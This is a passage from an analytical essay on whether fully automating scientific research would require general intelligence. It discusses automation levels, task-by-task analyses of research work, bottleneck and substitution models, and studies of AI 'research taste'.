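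Little had changed by November. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) stated that "humans are still central to AI development", even though agents could now complete nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), describes how OpenAI's staff divided the credit for two recent models. Researchers who work on safety, or on refining models after their main training, attributed all the main ideas to people. Some who work on the main training had developed solutions jointly with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them claimed to judge better than Codex which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

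*AutoResearch AI* ranks such arrangements from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4. At level 2, AI does substantial parts of the research and people check the results. At level 3, AI organises most of the work and people step in when something goes wrong. At level 4, ordinary research needs no people, though institutions may still oversee and audit it. *AutoResearch AI* treats level 4 as an upper bound that no system has reached. It puts The AI Scientist, which its creators presented as fully automated, at level 2, because people still have to judge whether its results are valid and new.

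Level 4 allows people some part in science, but it is unclear how large that part can be before the science no longer counts as fully automated. One way to decide is to compare the machine with a human laboratory. If a government funds a laboratory to work on malaria, an ethics committee approves its trials and volunteers take the drug, we would still say the laboratory did its own research. If people do no more than this for a machine, it seems fair to count the research as fully automated.

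An experiment by Google and Molecule.one in October 2026 illustrates the comparison. The companies combined Google's model Gemini 4 Argon with Molecule.one's laboratory platform, Maria, and asked the system to propose its own research direction. According to IT之家, they gave it only light guidance, such as to look for valuable new reagents that would make new reactions possible and to design reactions that could take place in a single vessel. Within three days it proposed a way to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule, and it later planned 384 experiments to test the idea.

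Chemists adjusted the plan before the robots ran it. Almost all the experiments failed, and the chemists discovered that this was because two starting materials used in nearly every experiment reacted with each other. The system then planned another round without those materials, and 37 of its 96 attempts worked. The initial instructions do not count against full automation, because they were no more specific than many calls for grant proposals. The chemists' work to find out why the reactions had failed does count against it, because that work is research.

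Judging is harder to classify because scientists who referee a paper act partly as outsiders and partly as colleagues doing science. Stockton's headline about peer review presents refereeing as one of the hardest parts of science. If human referees remain, one research task has arguably escaped automation. Comparing automated laboratories with human ones does not settle this, since human laboratories depend on outside referees too.

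Musslick and colleagues describe AutoRA, an open-source tool that proposes models of human behaviour, designs experiments to tell them apart and collects data from participants online. A machine of this kind could do without human researchers and still depend on people for every answer, as with the survey that undermined the reduction from the Turing test. They also mention proposals to replace participants with language models that mimic human behaviour. A machine that could mimic people successfully would itself be much closer to having human abilities.

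Automation also creates new work. Karnofsky imagines the point at which some set of AI systems can do everything in science and technology "that formerly required a human". That would not include supervising those systems, which did not exist before. Musslick and colleagues discuss the "paradox of automation", in which human oversight becomes more vital as an automated system becomes more efficient. The paradox arises only if the system still makes mistakes, which can lead to many others if nobody catches them. Machines could thus take over all the old tasks while people did the important new task of supervising them. Whether science would then be fully automated depends on whether full automation covers only the tasks of today's scientists or whatever tasks research turns out to involve.

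### One system or a collection

Karnofsky says PASTA can be "either a single system or a collection of systems". Kitano expects an AI Scientist to be a "constellation of software and hardware modules". Pachocki envisions "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). None of these definitions requires one system to do everything, so none requires any single system to have general intelligence.

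The number of systems matters less than what each one can do. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that a system of 950 agents based on its model Claude had made a discovery in molecular biology. Such a system is closer to a large team of similar generalists than to a group of specialists. If each agent can do most kinds of work, needing hundreds of them is no evidence against AI-completeness, since human science also takes many people.

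Karnofsky describes two ways of building PASTA. In one, developers train different AIs for different roles, such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, and then train others as managers and judges. Together, these AIs might be able to do research but nothing else. In the other, AIs first acquire general human abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming, and then learn science much as a student does. An AI that can learn chemistry from a textbook can presumably learn accountancy from one. Both would satisfy his definition, but only the second would be good evidence that AI able to automate science would also be generally intelligent.

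Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, find the same division among definitions of AGI. Some require an AI that can already do certain tasks, and others require one that can learn to do them. They prefer to measure how quickly a system learns. By that measure, a collection of specialist AIs that had mastered every existing branch of science would still fall short if it took years of retraining to enter a new one. It might also fall short of fully automating science, since new branches keep appearing.

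### General intelligence as an artificial scientist

*What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) connects general intelligence to science most closely. Bennett treats intelligence as the ability to adapt, and counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. He defines an AGI as "a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist", or an artificial scientist for short. Such a system "can prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments", which requires motives of its own, an ability to learn cause and effect, and a balance between acquiring knowledge and using it.

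If fully automating science means building an artificial scientist in this sense, the result is general intelligence by definition. The four premises are then unnecessary, and no discovery about machines or research could show the claim to be false. For the same reason, the claim leaves open the original question of whether a machine that can do research could also do the rest of what people do.

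Bennett's definition can also be read in two ways. Human scientists adapt to many things outside science, such as driving and raising children. If an artificial scientist must be able to adapt to all of that, it certainly has general intelligence, but the definition could equally have used a plumber as the standard. If it must adapt only as widely as research demands, the choice of a scientist matters, but whether research demands general intelligence is the point in dispute. Bennett argues that research demands a lot because an artificial scientist must be able to do all the things that AI researchers usually treat separately, from classification to planning. This argument about research needs the same support as the premises it resembles.

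Goldfeder and colleagues would object to any standard based on human ability. They argue that people are specialists in what evolution required of them and seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, loses to ordinary chess programs. They report Hassabis's reply that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention. The dispute matters less here because AI-completeness concerns the problems that humans can solve, however small a share of all possible problems those are.

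### Which readings make science AI-complete

In the table below, "trivial" means that the definition already includes general intelligence, or nearly does. "Plausible" means that the claim of AI-completeness depends on the disputed premises about research. "Unlikely" means that a bounded system, or people working alongside one, could probably meet the definition. The verdicts are not those of the people who proposed the definitions.

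| Reading of "fully automating science" | AI-completeness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Trivial | It is his definition of general intelligence. |
| Everything scientists do, in every field, in the way they do it | Trivial, or nearly | The work includes learning, conversation and judgment in their general form. |
| All research in every field, judged by its results, with no human researchers | Plausible | It follows if research requires general abilities and fails if search or a set of specialists is enough. |
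| The same, including laboratory work done by hand | Plausible | Robots make the goal harder to reach but add little evidence of general intelligence. |
| The same, with people as funders, overseers and subjects | Plausible | The machine does all the research, but it can consult people instead of having their abilities. |
| Karnofsky's PASTA | Plausible | It covers nearly all research, but systems trained for separate roles might be enough. |
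| Kitano's challenge, both goals | Plausible | Choosing topics and explaining discoveries take judgment and communication, though perhaps only within one field. |
| Kitano's first goal alone, discoveries at scale | Unlikely | Exhaustive search might achieve it where tests are cheap. |
| All AI research, including the choice of direction | Unlikely at first, plausible after a delay | The system could lack other human abilities but might build a system that has them. |
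| One self-contained field, such as algebra | Unlikely | Little in the field calls for abilities or knowledge from outside it. |
| Most research, with people choosing the questions and judging the results, as with OpenAI's intern | Unlikely | People can supply whatever the machine lacks. |

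## What researchers' work consists of, task by task

Most of the definitions that leave AI-completeness in doubt depend on how much of a scientist's work machines have taken over, so applying them requires knowing what that work is. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett went through it task by task in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Their essay contains the strongest empirical argument for something close to AI-completeness.

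Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time a machine can do all of a researcher's job, it will also be feasible to automate most other jobs. They were writing mainly about economics, and were objecting to an idea they found in essays and interviews by the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that AI will benefit the world chiefly by speeding up research. In one version of this idea, which they think gets the order wrong, AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". Their claim is weaker than saying that science is AI-complete, because it covers most jobs rather than all of them, but it has the advantage of resting on a description of what researchers do.

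### A medical scientist's fourteen tasks

The description comes from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US catalogue of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each involves. It includes a score for how important each task is to the job. Economists use O\*NET to estimate, for example, what fraction of American workers language models might affect.

Erdil and Barnett asked whether a machine could do each of a medical scientist's fourteen tasks by abstract reasoning alone. By abstract reasoning they meant purely linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities, such as those needed to write reports or code, or to prove theorems. AI companies had recently made rapid progress on these abilities with "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

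| Importance | Task, in brief | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease, prevention and treatment | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse samples of organs, tissues and cells | No |
| 82 | Standardise doses, immunisation methods and drug manufacture | Yes |
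| 78 | Develop new medical methods and instruments, and present the findings | No |
| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study health and bodily processes in animals and people | No |
| 75 | Write and publish journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate how diseases and parasites arise and spread | No |
| 70 | Use equipment such as electron microscopes | No |
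| 67 | Confer with health departments and industry on safety standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors, educators and other researchers | Yes |

Only six of the fourteen tasks passed, including one of the five most important. In their view, the critical parts of the job require hands-on skill, specialised equipment, coordination with other people, and the ability to keep track of a lot of varied information.

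Erdil and Barnett then extended the exercise to twelve common research occupations, using GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to sort each task by whether it needed only abstract reasoning, complex use of a computer, or somebody physically present. Much of the work again needed more than abstract reasoning. They concluded that a machine that fully automated research would probably have to operate ordinary software through a screen, coordinate with human teams, keep a complicated project going for a long time, and handle physical objects. They expect such a machine to arrive only after less capable ones have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

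Erdil and Barnett's list includes planning and communication, which are also among the five abilities in the four-premise argument. It has no separate items for research judgment or broad knowledge, but it adds manual work and the use of a screen.

### What the count can support

Erdil and Barnett say that they guessed the labels, and some of the guesses look doubtful. They marked teaching laboratory procedures as pure reasoning, though it is hard to teach someone to use a pipette without handling one. They marked conferring with health departments the same way, though they also say that coordinating with other people goes beyond reasoning. Changing both labels would leave four of the fourteen tasks marked as pure reasoning, which would strengthen their case. On the other hand, evaluating a drug's effects could consist largely of analysing data that someone else collected, in which case it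 belongs with the reasoning tasks. GPT-4.5's labels are no more reliable, since they are one language model's estimates of what reasoning can do.

The exact count may not matter much. Weighting the tasks by importance, for instance, only lowers the share that needs reasoning alone from 43% to 40%. It matters more which eight tasks need more than reasoning. Three of them are mainly manual (handling toxic materials, preparing samples and running equipment). These have little to do with the question, since the usual definitions of general intelligence leave out physical work. The other five are evaluating the effects of substances, planning and directing studies, developing methods, studying health and investigating diseases. Together, these more or less define medical research. So once the writing, advice and bench work are set aside, the remaining claim is that medical research takes more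 than abstract reasoning. That may well be true, but the count doesn't show what else it takes.

A list of tasks is a poor list of abilities, because different tasks can require the same abilities. Writing an article and writing a grant application draw on nearly the same ones, while planning a study may draw on all of them. If AI couldn't do the five research tasks because it lacked a single ability, such as pursuing a goal for months without losing track of it, one advance could move them all from "no" to "yes". Erdil and Barnett did name coherence over long stretches of work as one of the things AI lacked, and there has been progress on it since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. A medical study takes far longer, so the gap remains,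 but it isn't fixed.

Erdil and Barnett also had no comparison group. They labelled research jobs but not those of shop workers, estate agents and IT staff, which they expect to be automated sooner. Shop workers stock shelves and estate agents show people round houses, and a machine can't do either by abstract reasoning. On this test, a shop job might well score lower than a medical scientist's. The argument also depends on the physical and social parts of ordinary jobs being easier to automate than those of research. The word "routine" suggests that they are, and this is plausible for stocking shelves, but nobody measured it.

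Erdil and Barnett's conclusion also combines a claim about what would be feasible with a claim about what will be automated first. Only the feasibility claim bears on AI-completeness, and it could be true even if companies automated research before anything else. AI companies have good reasons to start with their own researchers, who are expensive, whose work the companies understand, and whose past projects they can use as training data. Few laws require a person to do that work, either. A company might therefore build a system that could do most office jobs and use it first on AI research.

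A machine may not need to do everything on the list. Some of the tasks exist because scientists have bodies, careers and students. A sealed robotic laboratory needs different safety procedures, a machine run by a single funder needs no grant applications, and a laboratory without technicians has none to teach. But teaching and grant applications are among the six tasks that Erdil and Barnett thought reasoning could handle, so dropping them removes the easy part of the job and still leaves the five research tasks to automate.

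### Sixty tasks of an AI researcher

Epoch AI later found O\*NET too coarse for measuring the automation of research. O\*NET's closest entry to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its fifteen tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". That describes almost everything such a researcher does, as Epoch AI points out in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

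Epoch AI's replacement divides this one kind of work into more than sixty tasks, drawn from earlier literature and brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", includes executing training runs and releasing systems to the public. Its subcategories are monitoring the runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping the service reliable for users, and each contains specific tasks. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times. It divided tasks more finely where they require "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will have taste.

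Each task then gets a rating for how far current AI automates it:

- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up.
- 2: AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3: AI does large chunks under close direction.
- 4: AI leads. It completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.
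- 5: AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

*AutoResearch AI* uses a similar scale to rate whole research systems, but rating tasks one at a time shows which of them an improvement affects. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. In this test, a system gets the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything to confirm the results. That is rapid progress, but it covers only a few tasks on a list of sixty.

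Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and expects the list to need correction. It also raises the objection that a machine may not need to do every task that human researchers do. AI systems may have no use for memos summarising key takeaways, for example, because they can communicate in other ways. More seriously, future systems might make progress by methods that look nothing like present AI research, in which case a list of human tasks would leave out the important part.

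In September 2026, Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own AI research and development. By its estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that over 90% of the work had reached level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. A level 5 system would have to notice a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without a person.

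Anthropic built this index from internal work records, including Slack messages, so it may have missed thinking that nobody wrote down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic is also rating its own product. The rise over six months is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the exact figure deserves less trust.

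A person still supervises work at level 4, so even at face value, 26% is not the share of research that machines have taken over entirely. That share was zero at Anthropic by the standard of the four-premise argument.

### The bottleneck formula

A task that stays with people also limits how much faster the whole process can go. Suppose machines take over a share *s* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and do it *k* times as fast. People do the rest at their old speed, and each step has to wait for the one before. A project that used to take 1 unit of time now takes (1 − *s*) for the human part and *s*/*k* for the machine part, so the speed-up is:

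speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. If a study used to take 100 weeks and machines now do 95% of the work 100 times as fast, it takes 5 + 0.95 = 5.95 weeks, a speed-up of about 17. Even if the machines were infinitely fast, the human 5% would still take five weeks, so the speed-up could not exceed 20.

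If a medical scientist's fourteen tasks each took the same amount of time, a machine that did the six reasoning tasks instantly would make the work 14/8, or 1.75, times as fast. Supervision also limits the speed-up when AI leads a task. If supervising each task takes a tenth of the time that doing it used to take, a laboratory where AI led everything could go at most ten times as fast.

The share *s* has to be a share of time. The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* doesn't justify setting *s* at 0.8, because 80% of the code may be much less than 80% of the job. A programmer also has to decide what to build and check that it works.

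Erdil and Barnett think bottlenecks of this kind explain why earlier automation did so little to speed up science. Programmers have long had code libraries, and more recently AI tools that write code, and laboratories have acquired many kinds of labour-saving equipment, yet none of this caused an explosion of progress. That fits the formula, but it could also have happened because the tools have so far covered only a small part of the work.

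### When one task can make up for another

The formula assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of every task, but researchers can often do more of the tasks that have become cheap and less of the others. If computer simulations cost almost nothing, a chemist can run thousands of them and test only the few most promising reactions in the lab.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, models a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on many research tasks. Its rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. He represents the strength of the bottlenecks by a number θ, which is always below zero. When θ is very negative, progress depends almost entirely on the weakest task. When θ is close to zero, doing more of one task can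 largely make up for doing less of another.

Let *C* be the machines' cost advantage, meaning how many times more of a task a dollar buys from a machine than from a person. Rearranging Jones's equation for the rate of progress then gives the speed-up over a laboratory with no machines:

speed-up = [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *C*^(−*η*)]^(−1/*η*), where *η* = θ/(θ − 1)

As θ goes to minus infinity, *η* goes to 1 and this becomes the bottleneck formula, with the cost advantage *C* in place of the speed *k*, so the bottleneck formula is the worst case of Jones's model. With machines doing 95% of tasks, the results for different values of θ are as follows.

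| Strength of bottlenecks | Speed-up when *C* = 100 | Limit as *C* grows |
|---|---|---|
| No substitution between tasks (θ = −∞) | 17 | 20 |
| Strong (θ = −3) | 29 | 54 |
| Moderate (θ = −1) | 48 | 400 |
| Almost none (θ close to 0) | 79 | no useful limit |

The same machines can thus speed up one field seventeen-fold and another nearly eighty-fold. However, θ is the hardest of the three numbers to observe.

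Jones also shows that a small improvement in the machines raises the rate of progress in proportion to the machines' share of spending. In the top row of the table, machines do 95% of the tasks but are so cheap that they take only 16% of the budget, so making them 1% better speeds up progress by about 0.16%. If machines did 96% of the tasks instead of 95%, the speed-up would rise from 17 to 20. Once machines do most of the work well, extending them to the remaining tasks speeds up progress much more than improving them further.

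How much work is left depends on how broadly one defines the goal. Jones's model can apply to a goal as narrow as determining one protein's structure or as broad as helping people live longer. AlphaFold does nearly all the work of the first, but predicting a protein's shape is one of many steps in designing a cancer drug. The others include finding the mutation responsible, learning how the resulting protein behaves in the cell, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. So automating a narrow piece of science is little evidence that the whole can be automated.

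In the model, Jones assumes that a laboratory gives a task to a machine only when the machine is cheaper. People may therefore keep doing tasks that machines could do, such as feeding mice, because their wages cost less than a robot. The share of research that people still do would then overestimate the share that machines can't do, which is the share that matters for AI-completeness.

### Davidson's reply

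*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply to Erdil and Barnett by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, addresses their argument that AI research might not speed up dramatically even if machines did all the thinking. It does not discuss their count of tasks. Progress in AI also requires experiments, which use a lot of computing power. If thinking and computing power are complements, so that more of one is of limited use without more of the other, a fixed stock of computers will eventually limit progress, however many automated researchers there are.

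Nobody had a good estimate of how strongly research labour and computing power complement each other in AI research, so Erdil and Barnett used one from US manufacturing. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the "elasticity of substitution". If it is below 1, the scarcer input caps output, and one study had put the value for labour and capital at 0.7. Using a standard formula with equal weight on both inputs, Davidson calculates that this would cap AI software progress at about six times today's speed, no matter how many automated researchers there were or how clever they were. Other economic estimates imply caps from 2 to 100 times today's speed.

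Davidson doubts that such figures apply to automated research. The data behind them typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation could increase the amount of thinking by a factor of many thousands. The data also reflect what happens when a firm hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey he cites was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. In the longer run, firms also reorganise their work to use whatever they have in abundance. More efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same computers, so the input assumed to be fixed also grows.

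He is less confident than these objections might suggest. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. He also says it is hard to know whether he disagrees with Epoch AI's overall conclusion.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well computing power and researchers substitute for each other, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Davidson, commenting on estimates of this kind, explains how that can happen. Computing power has become cheaper relative to wages. If computing power and researchers were complements, companies should have spent a growing share of their budgets on staff. They have not,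 which suggests that the two are substitutes. But experiments at the scale of the largest current models have become more expensive. By that measure, companies have spent a growing share on computing power as its price rose, as one would expect if the two were complements.

All this concerns how fast automated research would go, and a machine that did all of science at a human pace would still have fully automated it. But one of Davidson's points does apply to AI-completeness. He argues that there may be several ways to improve AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments or designing much better large ones, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Machines might likewise be able to work around a task they can't do, since trying many possibilities can sometimes replace judgment. Such a task prevents full automation only if every workable route to the result requires it.

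### The last few per cent

Bounded systems could do 95% of research and make it seventeen times as fast, and fully automating science would still be AI-complete if any task in the remaining 5% required general intelligence. The rise in Anthropic's index from under 1% to 26% is therefore compatible with either answer, as a rise to 95% would be.

The small share of work left to people can include the hardest task. Suppose a biologist spends an afternoon deciding which experiment to do and the next three years doing it, so that the decision takes less than 0.1% of the working time. A machine with no research judgment, but perfect at everything else, could take over more than 99.9% of the work. By the bottleneck formula, it could speed up the biologist's research more than a thousand-fold while still depending on a person for the one decision that people on both sides would call difficult. So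 an enormous acceleration of science would not by itself show that machines had fully automated it or had general intelligence.

That example treats judgment as a separate task that comes first. Defenders of AI-completeness could reply that judgment is part of almost everything researchers do. A scientist preparing samples notices that one looks odd and decides whether to start again, and a supervisor correcting Claude's work makes many similar small decisions. If so, a machine without judgment would fall far short of 99.9%, and many tasks would reach level 4 on Epoch AI's scale but go no higher.

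If science is a bounded set of skills, tasks should reach level 5 separately, as somebody builds a good enough tool for each. If the tasks depend on a shared general ability, many should stall at level 4 and then reach level 5 at around the same time. Claude's rapid rise at Anthropic looks a little more like the second pattern, since a single family of models went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it in six months. But people might also have started to trust the models with work the models could already do, and no task has yet moved from level 4 to level 5.

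## Choosing problems and judging results

Decisions that call for research judgment all have similar inputs and outputs. The inputs are open questions, the results so far, and the money, equipment and time needed to go further. The output is a choice to take up a question, drop a line of work or believe a result.

Suppose a laboratory can afford one of two projects, each costing £100,000. The first has a 50% chance of success and would be worth £300,000 if it succeeded. The second has a 10% chance and would be worth £2 million. On average the first brings in £150,000 and the second £200,000, so the second is the better choice. If an early experiment halves the second project's chances to 5%, finishing it is worth £100,000 on average, and the laboratory should stop if the remaining work would cost more than that.

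The arithmetic is easy once somebody has the numbers. Records of past projects can help estimate the chances of success and how far one bad experiment should lower them. It is harder to see how records could supply the £2 million figure, which depends on what people want, or the idea for the project.

### The easy and hard problems

Thinking of the project is part of what Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call the "hard problem" of science. In the "easy problem", a scientist has already specified a function to optimise, including its input, its output and a way to score the output. For protein structure, the input is a sequence of amino acids, the output is a shape, and the score reflects how far each part of the shape is from its true position. The scientist then collects data and lets an algorithm improve the score. This can take a lot of engineering,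 and is easy only in the sense that everyone knows from the start what would count as a better answer.

The hard problem is arriving at such a specification. Battleday and Gershman divide it into deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and deciding how existing knowledge constrains the theory. Scientists rarely do this just once, because they change the problem when a theory contradicts itself or explains more than they expected, or when new observations come in. Graduate students face a smaller version of this difficulty when they look for a topic.

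One of their examples, the discovery of oxygen, shows how much people can supply before an algorithm starts. Donald Rose and Pat Langley wrote a program called STAHLp that appeared to repeat the discovery. They gave it two beliefs from eighteenth-century chemistry:

1. Mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought escaped from metals on heating.
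2. Calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

Replacing "mercury" in the second belief with its ingredients from the first implies that calx consists of calx, phlogiston and the gas. Cancelling the calx leaves phlogiston and the gas equal to nothing, which cannot be right. STAHLp detected the contradiction and searched for the correction that would change its other beliefs least. It added the gas to the mercury in the first belief, which amounts to saying that mercury takes up oxygen when it turns into calx.

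Rose and Langley did much of the work before their program ran. They picked two facts out of many inconsistent ones, which included a good deal of inconclusive or negative evidence on whether metals other than lead gained weight when heated. They let a gas count as an ingredient of a compound, which most chemists in continental Europe at the time of the discovery would not have accepted. They also told the program to look for an equation with nothing on one side. Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist who named oxygen, had to work out for himself that the weights before and after a reaction should balance, and that he therefore had to measure the surrounding air.

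Sometimes the best way to handle a hard problem is to replace it with an easier one. Biologists originally wanted to explain how a chain of amino acids folds, step by step, into its final shape. The makers of AlphaFold2 (2020) tried to predict only the final shape, because they saw that this alone would be very useful. This also let them use a huge stock of protein sequences that contain little information about the folding process.

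These examples show that particular programs did not choose their own problems, but they don't rule out a program that could. Battleday and Gershman themselves describe The AI Scientist as arguably the first artificial scientist to address the hard problem, though they found that its ideas were mostly small additions to a model or combinations of strategies from the literature. Their conclusion that only humans can solve the hard problem is about the systems of 2024.

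### Importance and human purposes

The hard problem also suggests an argument that judgment requires general intelligence, because a question's importance depends on everything else people know and on what they want.

Suppose a biologist is deciding whether to study an enzyme from a soil bacterium. The decision could depend on whether a rival has already studied it, a new instrument has made the work cheap, or a report on an unrelated disease has just made the enzyme interesting. Nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter. The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw this difficulty in judgments of relevance generally.

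The choice of problems depends on what people want, too. According to Battleday and Gershman, sociological, aesthetic and practical considerations help determine what the problem is, and good supervisors teach students which problems matter and which explanations count. In his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, Norelli (2023) goes further and calls science "the art of explaining nature to humans". He built a program that taught itself the board game Othello well enough to challenge a former world champion. The program could not explain what it had learned, and Norelli does not count something as knowledge unless it can be passed on to people. If he is right, a machine would have to understand human curiosity, which extends to almost everything, to judge a discovery's importance.

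Both halves of the argument are weaker than they seem. Each human scientist knows a tiny fraction of what their colleagues collectively know, so a machine could match a scientist's judgment without knowing all of it. A machine can also have access to many facts without being able to do many tasks, and search engines are an example. A funder can state the purposes of research in a call for proposals without taking over the work. It is harder for the machine to work out what the funder would want after an unexpected result.

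### Learning judgment from records

People who think science is bounded can reply that a machine doesn't need to understand why something matters if it can learn from records what has mattered in a field. Researchers have tried this in several recent studies, usually calling the ability "taste".

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's impact as the number of citations it is expected to receive over all future years. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they made 720,341 pairs from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, rewarding correct guesses. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from 69.7% to 82.7%. A model with 4 billion rose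 from 58.1% to 77.3%, close to the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a leading general model without the special training. The larger trained model did about as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, scoring 83.1%.

That is fair evidence that one kind of judgment can come from narrow training, though the small models also began as general language models. But citations reflect fashion as well as importance, and they exist only for questions that somebody chose and finished studying. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) replaces them with an index of seven measures, with the same weights for all six disciplines it covers, from mathematics to finance. Ten language models generally predicted the index better with tools for looking up bibliometric data than by searching the web, which is not very surprising, since the index is itself bibliometric.

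Records of past results can also be used to test or train a model's ability to predict which research ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which worked better. Two leading models of the time, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used public leaderboards, which show which idea did better, to train models with 8 billion parameters first to pick the better idea and then to give reasons. This method only works in fields that score competing ideas on a shared measure, and most of science doesn't.

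Laboratory results are harder to forecast. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents full descriptions of real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and asked them to rank the outcomes from lowest to highest. In one task, the agents had to rank 13 chemical reactions that differed only in one additive, according to how much product each yielded. They could search the web, but not for the answers, and run simulations for up to eight hours. Experts avoided comparisons in which the outcome rises or falls steadily with one setting, because extending a trend takes little judgment.

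A perfect ranking scored 1 and random rankings averaged 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, the best of thirteen agent configurations averaged 0.478 and the worst 0.227. The researchers had picked these tasks partly for their difficulty. They also wrote 16 tasks from unpublished experiments without selecting for difficulty, and twelve of the configurations beat chance on those. Running GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort instead of medium took nearly five times as long and did not improve its score. The agents' rankings correlated more closely with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), apparently because the agents shared the same rules of thumb. A second agent's opinion would therefore be a weak check on the first.

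### Designing experiments and proposing ideas

Forecasting is only one input to a decision. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes predicting an outcome from choosing a particular project's next direction. Two other studies come closer to examining that choice.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested 24 human experts and 20 models on eight AI research tasks, with at least two experts on each. Participants only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so coding skill mattered little. Judgment here means using computing more efficiently. If the best expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

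Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. On average, the best model now designs experiments more efficiently than the best of a small group of experts, at least when someone has supplied the problem and the score. In Battleday and Gershman's terms, this is still the easy problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but we would expect a drop if knowing what to measure is part of the judgment.

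Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest humans began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Of the human submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component.

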